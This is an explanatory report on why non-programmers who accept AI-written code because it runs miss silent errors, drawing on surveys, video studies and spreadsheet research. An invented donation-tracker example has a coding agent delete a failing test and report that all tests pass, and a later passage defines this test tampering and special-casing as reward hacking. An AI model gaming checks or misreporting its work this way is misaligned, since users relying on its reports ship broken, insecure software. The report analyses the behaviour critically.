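# Errors That Survive When Non-Programmers Accept AI-Written Code Because It Runs

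## What does it mean to accept a program because it runs?

Vibe coding is making software by describing it to an AI system in ordinary language and judging the result mainly by running it, without reading the code. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term in a post on X on 2 February 2025. In the post, quoted in *Vibe coding* (Sarkar and Drosos, 2025), he wrote that he accepted every change, had stopped reading the "diffs" (displays of which lines have changed), and pasted error messages back to the AI without comment, which usually fixed the problem. Collins Dictionary made vibe coding its Word of the Year for 2025. The term has since broadened to cover most software development by conversation with an AI, according to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026).

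Karpathy is an experienced programmer who could have read the code but chose not to. A non-programmer, meaning someone without programming training or professional coding experience, cannot judge code by reading it. Non-programmers now build applications on conversational platforms such as Bolt and Replit. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (2026) cites reports that they make up 63% of vibe-coding users, though this second-hand estimate gives only a rough sense of scale. When non-programmers accept a program because it runs, they also accept some errors, and which ones depends on what a run can reveal.

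The AI system is usually a coding agent, which writes and edits files, runs programs and revises its work with little human help. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes one such agent, which searches the existing files for context, edits them, and then verifies the result, for instance by running tests. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the agent stops by default when the model judges the task complete or needs more information. The agent therefore writes, runs and revises code within a turn, and between turns the person looks at the outcome and types the next request.

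Earlier assistants did less; GitHub Copilot began as a kind of autocomplete that suggested lines while a programmer typed. Kemper (2025), in *When the Vibes Are Off*, contrasts the old rule that somebody reviews and tests all code before release with vibe coding, where quality control consists of further prompts. Many programmers now let AI agents write all their code but still read it and care about its structure. *Vibe Coding* (2026), an entry on the software author Martin Fowler's website, calls this "agentic programming" to distinguish it from vibe coding. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026), a review of 266 sources, separates two definitions of vibe coding. The minimum definition leaves open how closely anyone reads the code. Under the stricter one, which is the only one that describes a non-programmer, people mostly skip the reading and accept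 or reject the program based on its observed behaviour.

Programmers who say they are vibe coding tend to be less hands-off than Karpathy's post describes. Sarkar and Drosos analysed about eight and a half hours of video in which programmers talked through their work. The programmers would set a goal, prompt, look over the code, accept or reject it, try the application, spot problems, then prompt again or edit by hand. Sarkar and Drosos call the retreat from handling code "material disengagement", but it was only partial. One programmer accepted a large batch of changes within two seconds because a glance was enough to recognise them as right. Another met a blank screen and went straight to the browser's developer console to find the error. Someone who neither looks over the code nor repairs it by hand is left with the acceptance loop, which is to prompt, run the program, report what looks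 wrong, prompt again, and stop when the program seems to work. Sarkar and Drosos could not tell whether non-programmers have other ways of coping, because the videos showed only programmers.

### A donation tracker

In an invented example, a volunteer at a small charity keeps its donations in a notebook. She asks a coding agent for a web page where she and three colleagues can enter each donation with a name, an amount and a date, see the total for this year, and download the list for the thank-you letters. A few minutes later she has a link to the page.

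She enters a donation of £20 and gets a red error message, which she pastes back to the agent. The second version accepts the donation, but the total stays at zero. In the third, the total works but the download button does nothing. She reports both problems. The fourth version accepts all five of her practice donations, shows a total of £185, which matches her own sum, and downloads a file that opens. The agent also says that all tests pass. She sends the link to her colleagues.

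| What the volunteer saw | What was also true of the fourth version |
|---|---|
| Five donations between £15 and £60 went in correctly | An amount typed as "1,250" goes in as 1 |
| The downloaded file had a date on every row | The file swaps day and month, so 3 April comes out as 04/03 |
| The donor list opened when she followed the link | The list opens for anyone who has the address |
| "Total this year" matched her sum | The program adds up every donation on record, whatever its year |
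| The agent reported that all tests pass | One test, on correcting a donation, had failed, and the agent deleted it; a corrected amount leaves the old one in the total |

A different run would have exposed some of these errors. If she had typed one large amount with a comma, or corrected a practice donation, the total on her screen would have been wrong. The yearly total stays right until January unless she thinks of entering an old donation. The open donor list works normally for her, so she would have to visit the address as a stranger to discover that it is open. No run could have shown her that the test was deleted, because the test is not part of the running program.

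*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) describes a non-professional who pasted in 31 error messages in a row.

### Failures, specifications and tests

A visible failure is a crash, an error message or a plainly wrong result that the user notices when she runs the program. The red message, the zero total and the dead button were visible failures. The five faults in the right-hand column are silent errors, which produce no signal the user notices, so she accepts the program. Both definitions depend on who is looking, so the swapped dates would be a visible failure to anyone who compared the file with the notebook.

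A specification is everything the program should do, including requirements the user never states. The volunteer's request was one sentence long, but her specification also included the rule that strangers must not read donors' names, which it would not have occurred to her to type. The agent has to fill such gaps, and it rarely asks the user how. In the real sessions in *SWE-chat* (2026), agents stopped to ask a clarifying question in only 3% of turns.

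In *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026), Cristina Mancas, a primary-school teacher with no programming background, had Google AI Studio build an application for managing school trips from a detailed written description. She and her co-author, a database expert, deliberately left out the rule that one class cannot make the same trip twice on the same day, and the application accepted a duplicate trip. It also let them move a trip by a 2025 class to 2030, and to the year 1.

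Users can also accept code that does almost what they wanted. In one video that Sarkar and Drosos watched, a programmer asked for historical exchange rates but didn't say he wanted a range of dates. The tool returned a picker for a single date, and he accepted it. When he later asked explicitly for a range in another part of the application, the new code still fetched only one date, which he attributed to the earlier choice.

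A test, in the programmer's sense, is an automatic check that runs part of a program and compares the result with the right answer, which somebody has to know. Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026) point out in *FlowCheck* that tools which generate tests from existing code tend to record what the code does now, so a silent error can end up as the expected result. The volunteer did one real test by hand when she added up five donations and compared the sums. A visible test is one the agent can see while it works, and a held-out test is one that people keep from the agent and use only to judge the finished program.

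### Five ways an error escapes a run

Running a program shows how it handles the inputs someone tries but reveals little about the rest, so errors triggered by untried inputs can survive. The school-trips application had a rule about pupils' birth dates, and its calendar control refused dates before 2013. But when Mancas and Mancas typed dates by hand, the application stored any date, including future ones. A user who tested the rule only with the calendar would reasonably have concluded that it worked.

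*The output is wrong but plausible.* The user can see the evidence on screen but takes it for correct. The school-trips query called "Debtors" listed every pupil on a trip, including those who had paid. Vir and colleagues describe a shop page that displays "Discount applied!" when the buyer enters a valid code but neither displays nor saves the reduced total. Wrong numbers are harder to notice than wrong messages because they look like right ones. Uddin (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding the Future?*, worries about a calculator for building sites that understates the clearance a falling worker needs. Plausible wrong output often comes from a fallback, a substitute value or action that a program uses when the intended step fails. If a currency service does not respond and the program quietly applies last year's rate, the page still shows a price.

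*The missing property has no visible effect.* Security is the main case. A vulnerability is a fault that lets someone read, change or control what they should not, and the program usually looks the same to its owner with or without it. The volunteer's page needed an extra step, such as a login, to protect the donor list, but she had never asked for one and had no reason to notice that it was missing. The related-work discussion in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) says that if the person does not supply the security requirement, the program ships with the generator's default.

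*The fault appears only later*, with more data, more users, a restart or a further change. Vir and colleagues had three AI systems each build four small applications through four scripted rounds of prompts, and found 23 distinct failures. All three image galleries saved a user's favourites by their position in the list, so after a reload the favourites pointed to different pictures. Later prompts also undid earlier work. All three systems first enforced a rule that a conference speaker could fill only one slot, then stopped enforcing it when a new prompt allowed several speakers per slot. Each round of the acceptance loop can therefore break something the user has already checked. The volunteer checked the total in the third version, but that was weak evidence that the total was still right in the fourth.

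An agent that has to make a failing test pass can repair the program, or it can edit, delete or weaken the test, which is called test tampering. It can also leave the test alone and write code that gives the right answer only for the inputs it knows the test will use, which is called special-casing. Both are forms of reward hacking, which means satisfying the measure of success without doing the intended task. A programmer who reads the changes may notice, but the volunteer can't tell from "all tests pass" whether the agent fixed the program or removed the test.

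A single mistake in the code can get past a person in several of these five ways at once. The error with the £1,250 donation went unnoticed because nobody typed that amount, but when a colleague does, the total will rise by £1 and probably still look plausible. The deleted test hides a fault only until somebody corrects a donation.

### What would count as direct evidence

To learn which errors survive in practice, researchers would ideally have non-programmers use a current agent to build something they need and decide for themselves when it is finished. An expert would then audit the programs they accepted. Very little research does all of this. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* that the field has mostly measured whether agents complete tasks alone. Ten of the 266 sources that Siddeeq and colleagues reviewed were experiments or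 user studies.

Most studies provide only part of the evidence. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) is a survey of 162 vibe coders, including non-coders, about what they do, but it does not include an audit of what they built. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) documents 1,186 confirmed vulnerabilities in 200 publicly deployed applications, but an audit of programs cannot show what their makers checked before accepting them. Vir and colleagues wrote the prompts themselves and checked the results against expectations they had written down beforehand, so their study had no users who might have caught or missed a failure. Uddin simulated users by having an AI model write requests in the manner of a safety manager, a foreman and a construction worker. Small, older models answered each request once, with no follow-up.

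The school-trips case comes closest, but it involves only one teacher and one application. Her co-author added four technical requirements to the description, which a non-programmer working alone would probably not have known to ask for. They then spent more than 24 hours testing an application the agent had built in about seven minutes. Their testing showed which errors could be found, but not which ones the teacher would have accepted. The agent's summary had listed the birth-date rule as implemented, so a less patient user might well have stopped testing after reading it.

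## How do people who cannot read code check it?

Few people will test an application as thoroughly as Mancas and Mancas did. For *From Prompting to Verification*, Ahmed Fawzy, Amjed Tahir and Kelly Blincoe surveyed 162 vibe coders in February 2026 to find out what people usually do, and compared three groups of 54. The non-programmers, whom the paper calls "non-developers", had no formal programming training or professional experience. Novices had done tutorials, coursework or small projects, and professionals had written, maintained or reviewed code for a job or for research.

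The researchers recruited respondents through Prolific, an online platform for study participants. Of the 181 responses, they dropped 13 that were unfinished and six that took less than four minutes. Respondents chose their own group, and the groups were not clearly separated. Of the 96 people the researchers could match to an answer from about four weeks earlier, 25 had moved to another group, though only one had moved between non-developer and professional. Only 46% of the non-programmers said they never code without AI, so some of the others may know a little code.

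Non-programmers mostly build things for themselves. They vibe code as a hobby (65%) or for personal projects (56%) more often than for work (28%). Among professionals, 69% do it for work, 59% for personal projects and 35% as a hobby. Novices favour personal projects (72%) and use vibe coding for work about as rarely as non-programmers do. About 17% of non-programmers and 15% of novices use it for production work in their jobs, compared with a third of professionals. But nearly a third of non-programmers build web or mobile applications, close to the professionals' 37%.

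Of the non-programmers, 78% used ChatGPT, 6% used Claude, and 2% used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Their answers therefore probably describe using a chatbot more than using a coding agent.

### What people say they do

Respondents rated statements about their habits from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives each group's median, or middle, answer.

| Habit | Non-programmers | Novices | Professionals |
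|---|---|---|---|
| Usually run the code once to see if it works | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Test or review the code carefully before using it | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ask the AI to find or fix its own mistakes | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Trust code they don't fully understand | 3.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Run code without checking it first | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reprompt instead of debugging by hand | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Sometimes give up on debugging because they can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

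Running the code to see if it works was equally common in all three groups. Only the last two rows show differences between groups that are hard to attribute to chance. Group membership accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers on reprompting and 7% on giving up, so the groups still overlap a great deal.

Respondents also reported how often they check AI-generated code before using it. About 45% of professionals said "always", and the most common answer among novices was "often". Non-programmers' answers spread further down the scale, and they were the only group in which anyone answered "never".

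The similar medians in the second row don't show that the groups check equally well, because non-programmers may mean something different by checking. At least half of them agreed that they test or review the code carefully, and at least half agreed that they usually run it once to see if it works. Some presumably agreed with both. A professional who reviews code carefully has probably read it, but someone who can't read code may well mean clicking through every page and looking at the results. The volunteer with the donation tracker could truthfully have said that she tested it carefully, since she entered five donations and added them up herself.

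Non-programmers also knew that AI-generated code can be wrong. Like the other groups, they tended to agree that it sometimes looks correct but misbehaves when run, and that it can hide deeper problems. The researchers call this a possible "perception–action gap", in which people at every level of experience recognise the risk but differ in their ability to act on it. They offer it as a hypothesis because they inferred it from what people reported. The statements were also general, as the researchers note, and didn't ask about particular risks such as security holes, so someone could agree with them without knowing where to look for problems.

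### Does experience change the habit?

Professionals differ from non-programmers in several ways at once, so the researchers tried to separate the effects of those differences. The groups differed on three habits: reprompting, giving up on debugging, and how often people check. For each habit, the researchers fitted an ordinal logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a higher answer change with one factor while the others stay the same. The factors were the person's group, how long ago they took up vibe coding, their weekly hours of vibe coding, and their weekly hours of other coding.

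With all four factors in the model, group no longer predicted any of the three habits, but weekly hours of coding without AI predicted two of them. Each step up the scale of weekly hours went with 15% lower odds of a higher answer on reprompting and 15% higher odds of checking more often. Each step up in how long people had been vibe coding went with 16% lower odds of a higher answer on reprompting, but had almost no link with checking.

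The researchers conclude that coding practice and exposure to the tools shape these habits, rather than group membership itself. That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. None of the factors predicted giving up on debugging, even though the groups differed more on that than on reprompting. Professionals' estimated odds of checking were 40% higher than non-programmers', with a 95% confidence interval from 17% lower to 134% higher. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a real difference between the groups. Participants were also surveyed only once, so we can't tell whether coding practice makes people check more or whether careful people are more likely to write code themselves.

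The most important finding for non-programmers may be that there was no link between time spent vibe coding and checking. This suggests that people don't start checking more just because they have used the tools for longer, though only a study that followed the same people over time could confirm it.

All these answers are also self-reported, and people may exaggerate how careful they are. Professionals have more reason to do so because checking code is part of their job, and the researchers acknowledge that professionals may have played down their weaker habits. Some of the gap between professionals and non-programmers could therefore come from how frankly each group answered.

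### Kinds of checking in people's own accounts

The survey's statements came from an earlier review, *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025), which drew 518 accounts of what people did or thought from 101 blog posts, articles and other online sources about vibe coding. The review sorted the 132 accounts about checking into seven categories.

Three of the categories describe most of what a non-programmer can do in the acceptance loop. "Run-and-see validation" means running the code and treating success as proof that it is correct. "Uncritical trust" means assuming the code works and accepting it without any validation. In the third, people rely on the AI to find and correct its own mistakes. The volunteer used run-and-see validation when she tried her practice donations. When she read that all tests pass and checked no further, she both delegated the check to the AI and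 trusted its answer.

Run-and-see validation makes up only 2% of the review's accounts of checking, although the typical survey respondent in every group reported doing it. This discrepancy is probably due to how the researchers defined their categories. The largest category, "skipped QA" (quality assurance), has 36% of the accounts and covers people who bypass structured testing or review and rely "only on execution success", which is very close to run-and-see validation. Manual testing or editing accounts for 29%, uncritical trust for 18% and delegation to the AI for 10%.

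These figures also don't measure how common each habit is among vibe coders. Fawzy and colleagues looked for signs of vibe coding, including minimal or no testing. They excluded accounts by experienced developers who reviewed the code critically and didn't skip checks, which makes careless habits look more common than they are. They also counted remarks by journalists and commentators about what other people do. The review is better evidence for the range of habits, and the survey is better evidence for how widespread they are. Delegation, for example, makes up a tenth of the accounts, but the typical survey respondent in every group agreed that they ask the AI to find or fix its own mistakes.

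### Watching people at work

Researchers have to watch people work to see what they check before deciding that a program works. *Building Software by Rolling the Dice* (Chou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) analysed seven YouTube recordings of people vibe coding, which totalled about 16 hours and 254 prompts, as well as 13 videos in which people discussed their experience of it. Two of the seven recordings were of people who were not professional programmers.

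One of those two, a streamer, spent nearly five hours building a web application with Claude Code, accepted every change and never opened a file. Of the streamer's 79 prompts, 43 contained a pasted error message, including 31 in a row over about an hour. The streamer envied senior developers who knew what the technical terms in error messages meant.

The streamer judged the program by what appeared on the screen and what the agent said about it. After asking the agent to summarise the technical output, the streamer asked, "Is this error important? Do we need to fix it?" This let the agent decide what counted as a mistake, as well as correct it. An error message is normally the only sign of failure that a non-programmer can be sure of noticing, but if the agent calls it harmless, the user may accept the program anyway. The streamer also had to ask for the address of the application's admin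 page, and so is unlikely to have checked who else could open it.

This trust was reluctant. The streamer complained about getting the same errors again and again, but said "I assume the AI knows what it's doing" and let the agent run commands on the computer without asking permission. These doubts did not lead to a different way of checking. The survey's non-programmers, who agree that AI code hides problems, may also doubt the code without changing how they check it.

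The other non-professional, who was building a mobile app, didn't read the code either, but knew the project's file structure well enough to direct the agent to particular files. Chou and colleagues found that this person, whose background suited the project, sent repetitive prompts much less often. So people who don't read the code can still differ a lot in what they know about it. One of the five professionals, who was making a 3D game, also never read the code. This person admitted not knowing enough about game engines to instruct the AI properly, and sent repetitive prompts about as often as the web-application builder.

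The professionals who did read code also checked it in ways that don't require reading it. One saw all the tests passing and suspected that the AI had written them just to pass, so they printed values while the program ran, discussed unusual cases with the AI and found a bug. Another added a feature, then tried different combinations of options and asked the AI whether letting users add any header (extra information sent with a web request) would create a vulnerability. Anyone could try options or ask that question, but knowing which combinations and questions to try is harder and seems to come from having seen programs break.

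Some non-professionals get that knowledge from other people. In one of the opinion videos, a non-professional described asking professional developers to look for security problems. Another had believed the project was a mobile app until it turned out to be a website.

Most of the streamers also made up new requirements in response to what the AI produced, and all seven accepted or refined its first attempt instead of asking for alternatives. This makes checking harder, because people can only notice that a result is wrong by comparing it with some idea of the right one. If that idea comes from the program itself, a plausible mistake can become part of the plan. The volunteer could check at least the total against her notebook, but someone who asks for "a dashboard" and likes the result may have nothing to check it against.

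These videos are hard to generalise from, partly because the streamers had an audience. One professional announced that they would accept everything without reading it because that was what vibe coding meant. Sarkar and Drosos warn of the same problem in the videos they studied, whose creators liked to stress how quick and easy the process was. Unlike Sarkar and Drosos, Chou and colleagues included non-professionals, partly by searching YouTube for "no experience", but this yielded only two recorded sessions. Their study examined how people worked and did not audit the finished programs, so we do not know which errors the web-application builder accepted.

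### The habit is older than coding agents

People accepted programs based on their output long before AI could write them. *The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering* (Ko, Abraham and colleagues, 2011) reviews research on "end-user programmers", who write programs mainly to get a result for themselves, such as a teacher who builds a spreadsheet to track grades. It cites a projection that in 2012 over 55 million people in the United States would use spreadsheets and databases at work, often writing formulas or queries, compared with fewer than 3 million professional programmers.

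The definition of end-user programming depends on the program's purpose, not the programmer's skill. A professional developer who writes a quick script for private use is also doing end-user programming, and will usually hold the script to a lower standard than code for customers. Most end-user programmers test and debug because their programs contain errors, but the program is only a means to another goal. Much like the streamers, the spreadsheet users described in earlier research build piece by piece, put practical use ahead of technical correctness, and work out what they need as they go, according to *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), a study of spreadsheet agents that cites this research.

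Overconfidence may be part of the explanation. Panko found in *Two Experiments in Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* that people who build spreadsheets are strongly overconfident, and suggests that this could explain why they rarely test their work. The survey's non-programmers don't sound overconfident about AI-generated code, but a person can distrust such code in general and still trust a program they have just seen work.

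People may judge code by its output even when the code is in front of them. *GridBook* (Srinivasa Ragavan, Hou and colleagues, 2022) presented a spreadsheet that turned users' requests in ordinary language into normal formulas and let them see the request, the formula and the result. The twenty data analysts who tried it relied heavily on "eyeballing" the result, or looking it over to see whether it seemed right, and did little reading of formulas or rigorous testing. They also said that the generated formulas were hard to understand, even when they knew the formula language.

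These analysts worked with data for a living, and a formula is tiny compared with a web application, so being unable to read code can't be the whole reason people check by looking at the output. Looking is quick and often works, while reading someone else's formula takes effort even for people who know how. Unlike the analysts, though, a non-programmer can't switch to reading the code when the output starts to look suspicious.

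Spreadsheet users who get stuck have traditionally also been able to ask whoever made the spreadsheet. In *Spreadsheet Comprehension* (Srinivasa Ragavan, Sarkar and Gordon, 2021), people trying to understand a spreadsheet often could not find the information they needed and resorted to guessing. Eventually, 12 of the 15 participants decided to go back to its author. A non-programmer with a question about her application can only ask the agent, as the streamer did. A human author can usually say what a column was for. An agent will also answer, but Chou and colleagues cite research showing that AI models' explanations of their own reasoning are often plausible without being faithful to it.

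A quick look at the output can be enough for a program that one person uses at home, which is what most of the survey's non-programmers were making. If a total looks odd, the person who notices also built the program. Ko and colleagues point out that testing matters more when other people start to use a program, because its maker then has to plan for a wider range of uses, and that code nobody tested properly can suddenly need much more rigorous attention because it has turned out to be useful to others. The volunteer's donation tracker reached that point when she sent the link to her three colleagues, who would type amounts and dates that she had never tried.

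## Can they find the errors when asked to look?

Non-programmers may accept faulty programs because they barely check them, or because they check and can't tell what is wrong. If the problem is lack of effort, a warning and a reward should largely fix it. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, gave marketing and sales professionals both and asked them to list what was wrong with an AI's work.

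### Eight analyses and a bonus for finding flaws

Virk and Liu recruited ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development. All had a degree and used marketing data at least monthly, but none had worked as a programmer or data scientist. Each person judged eight analyses of the same 27 weeks of sales and marketing figures for an imaginary television company. An AI model, Llama 3.1 70B, had written the code for each analysis and revised it until it ran without an error message. Participants saw only the model's plain-language explanation of its methods and results, which Virk and Liu had corrected wherever it did not match the code.

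Every task came with a highlighted note saying that the AI often makes mistakes and that some are hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words before listing its shortcomings, including missing steps. The three who did best earned a $6 bonus on top of $8 in pay. Virk and Liu had identified at least one flaw in every analysis, and the table gives an example from each.

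| Question for the AI | A flaw in its answer | Could it mislead a decision? | What would help a reader notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which new variables help predict sales? | Leaves out the delayed effect of marketing | No | Technical and marketing knowledge |
| Which model predicts sales best? | Reports an error figure that is hard to interpret | Yes | Technical knowledge or general critical thinking |
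| How can the company maximise sales? | Treats a competitor's online advertising as something to adjust | Yes | Marketing knowledge |
| How much would the best price between $800 and $1,200 raise sales? | Tests only $1,000 | Yes | Technical knowledge or general critical thinking |
| Why do similar weeks have different sales? | Mentions outside influences but doesn't discuss any, such as holidays | No | Technical and marketing knowledge |
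| What drives growth over several weeks? | Compares sales only with the same week's marketing | Yes | Technical knowledge |
| Why do sales suddenly peak? | Ignores holidays | No | Marketing knowledge |
| How do promotions affect sales? | Assumes each extra promotion helps as much as the last | Yes | Technical and marketing knowledge |

Participants did not find any flaw consistently. Only one person noticed many of them, and all ten missed some that could have led to a bad decision. Technical language can't be the whole explanation, because 72% of the flaws that participants identified involved data science. They also missed problems in their own field. Most didn't notice that the analysis of sales peaks left out holidays. When the AI looked for ways to maximise sales, it considered only levels of advertising spending the company had already tried, and nobody pointed out that the company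 could spend more.

People noticed explicit mistakes more readily than omissions. In the first task, for example, nobody named a variable that the AI should have added. A wrong step is visible on the page, but to notice a missing one, readers need their own idea of what a complete answer contains. The volunteer with the donation tracker had the same difficulty noticing that it lacked a login, which she had never asked for.

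Some objections were also mistaken. One participant wanted the AI to use more data for testing its model than for training it, which reverses normal practice. In the acceptance loop, a user would send a complaint like that back to the agent, which might well act on it.

### One price out of a range

The pricing question was how much sales would rise above average if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200. The AI needed to compare predicted sales at several prices across that range, but it predicted sales only at $1,000. Its analysis therefore couldn't show whether another price, such as $850, would sell more. Noticing the error takes no knowledge of statistics, because the method plainly uses one price when the question is about a range. Five of the ten participants caught it.

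Virk and Liu suspected that the AI's decisions were hard to spot in paragraphs of text, and that readers struggled to imagine what else the AI could have done. They tested both ideas in a second survey, with 18 new participants and new answers from the same model. This time the explanations laid out the method in separate steps. For half of the tasks, each participant also saw two alternatives to each step, such as a different way of measuring a model's errors.

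Eight of nine people caught the pricing flaw when the explanation laid out the steps. Four of nine did when it also included alternatives. Virk and Liu think the alternatives may have been too technical and overwhelmed people when the flaw was simple. But on four other tasks, the people who saw alternatives found the most flaws by a large margin. These flaws had little to do with the alternatives, so seeing other options may just have made people think harder.

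The pricing result is weak evidence about how to present AI work. If the alternatives made no difference, a gap as wide as eight of nine against four of nine would still arise by chance about one time in eight. The pricing flaw was also the only one for which laying out the steps helped substantially. Because the AI's answers were new, the five of ten in the first survey is not a clean baseline. The small samples can establish that educated, motivated people who expect mistakes may still miss obvious ones, but not how often this happens.

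Llama 3.1 70B dates from 2024 and is far weaker than current models, so the surveys are weak evidence of how often today's agents make such mistakes. It is also unclear whether people would catch today's mistakes more easily. If better models mostly stop making crude errors, the errors that remain could be harder to notice.

Hiding the code was fair to participants who could not have read it. They were better informed than most non-programmers because the researchers had checked the explanations against the code. But they could not run anything, ask the AI a question or compare the results with records they knew well. Some wanted charts or concrete figures. Virk and Liu acknowledge that people might detect more errors in their usual work. The surveys measure how well people judge a described method, which is only part of what a user does with a working application.

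### Inspectors who can read the formulas also miss errors

Research on spreadsheets suggests that part of the difficulty is not specific to non-programmers. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, reviewed nine experiments in which more than 1,000 people inspected spreadsheets and found, on average, 60% of the errors. In one study, experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors. Seven of the errors were each missed by more than 60% of the developers, and nobody found all 14. Panko adds that people are especially bad at detecting omissions. In another study, experienced spreadsheet users inspected faster than inexperienced users but did not find more errors.

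Even a group that checks a spreadsheet cell by cell catches only about 80% of the errors, according to *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008). One reason is that people often build spreadsheets for problems nobody has modelled before, so they have no correct answer to compare the results with. *Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements* (2026) makes this point about AI-generated spreadsheets. Anyone can quickly confirm that such a spreadsheet uses formulas and labels properly, but confirming that its results are accurate is much harder. Simple tests, such as setting every input to zero, expose only certain errors.

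A low error rate per formula can also be misleading, because a total may depend on many formulas. Panko reports that people working alone in 14 laboratory studies got 3.9% of cells wrong. If each formula has a chance *e* of being wrong and *N* formulas feed into a total, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − *e*)^*N*, assuming errors are independent. At 3.9%, the chance is 63% for 25 formulas and 98% for 100. Someone who checked five of the formulas perfectly would find nothing wrong 82% of the time. The 3.9% describes people's own formulas rather than AI-generated code, but a few successful checks are equally weak evidence that the rest of a large program is correct.

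### Confidence that outruns the evidence

Users accept code once they are satisfied with it, so overconfidence can lead them to accept it too early. Panko (2008), in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, had 80 students build an income forecast spreadsheet from a written description and then estimate the chance that they had made an error. The 35 students who worked alone estimated 18% on average, but 86% of them had made at least one error, compared with 27% of the groups of three. When one class saw the results, well over half of the students who had worked alone still thought their own spreadsheet was correct.

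In a second experiment with 55 students, Panko told some beforehand what share of earlier students had got the tasks wrong. Of those he warned, 25% got both spreadsheets right, compared with 7% of the others. The sample is small, so the size of this benefit is uncertain. Three quarters of the students he warned still made errors, much as Virk and Liu's participants missed flaws despite a warning.

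Students in the second experiment also became more confident, with their average estimate of the chance of error falling from 49% before they built the spreadsheets to 38% afterwards. Panko had predicted this, reasoning that people notice and fix some of their mistakes and take this as a sign that they are good at catching them. The acceptance loop could have the same effect. By the time the volunteer tried the fourth version, she had watched several visible failures disappear. This may have made her more confident in it, even though it gave her no information about the silent errors.

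People who use an AI assistant can write less secure code while believing it is more secure. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people five security-related programming tasks. Most were students, and all had shown they could read simple code. The 33 who had an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, wrote secure answers less often than the other 14 on four of the five tasks. When the task was to add a student to a database, 36% of those with the assistant wrote code that would let an attacker insert commands, compared with 7% of those without it. Yet on every task, the people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the others rated theirs. One of them submitted an insecure answer after testing the assistant's code and seeing it pass.

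That experiment is now mostly of historical interest, because Codex was much weaker than current agents. The control group was also small. When Perry and colleagues combined the tasks and adjusted for experience, the difference in security fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). The experiment is still a useful warning against treating a user's confidence as evidence that a program is secure.

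*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that users who thought they understood their AI-assisted code better tended to score higher on questions about it. They could still be overconfident, because everyone can overestimate their understanding even if those who rate themselves higher do understand more. The study also found that people who used a coding agent understood their code less well than people who used a chatbot.

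People's confidence in their evaluation of AI output is a poor guide to whether the evaluation is right when that confidence depends on the errors they noticed. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), novice software engineering students rated 82% of 962 AI outputs as perfect. They felt less confident in their evaluation when they saw minor flaws. The 82% doesn't measure the AI's accuracy, because a student who missed a flaw would also have rated the output as perfect, and probably felt more confident.

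### Explanations can increase trust in wrong answers

Someone who can't read code depends heavily on the AI's explanation of it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with an AI's answers, some right and some wrong. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the AI linked to sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Usually no outside source can confirm that a custom-built program does what its owner wanted, so users of coding agents may have to look for contradictions instead.

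Programmers don't always benefit from explanations either. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an AI-written assertion. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of the function's result. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is close to chance. Their confidence was about the same in both cases. Explanations did not improve accuracy overall, and explanations that left out part of what an assertion required made the programmers more confident than no explanation did.

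This complicates the common recommendation to add detailed explanations. *TableTalk* (2025) made that recommendation after spreadsheet users accepted AI-generated formulas in which evaluators later found errors. An explanation can help someone who compares it with what they wanted, but explanations that researchers had checked by hand weren't enough for Virk and Liu's participants.

### When people do find the errors

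Some people detect silent errors quite well, and their methods suggest what the others lack. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the researchers had planted a silent error that the supplied checks did not catch. They told participants that these checks covered only basic functionality, but did not tell them about the planted errors.

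Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors with a recorded outcome. The six beginners, who were the closest to non-programmers, fixed 17% of theirs, compared with 57% for the seven advanced programmers. Lack of effort explains few of the failures, because people did some checking of their own in 65 of the 71 cases. But in 23 cases the checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work. When people missed an error, they usually still rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5.

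In one task, for example, the agent wrote a billing program that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning an ordinary example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. But in five of the 35 cases where participants produced evidence that could have exposed the error, they looked at it without realising what it meant.

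After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done. They fixed 51% of the silent errors in the second round, up from 28% in the first. Their checks were better targeted and they interpreted the results better, but they did not check more often. The improvement is encouraging for non-programmers, though practice may account for some of it, because the refund test requires knowing how refunds work, not how to read Python. But the feedback came from researchers who knew where the errors were, and a non-programmer working alone rarely has such help.

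A recent visible failure may also make people more careful for a while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct result came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the effect as suggestive.

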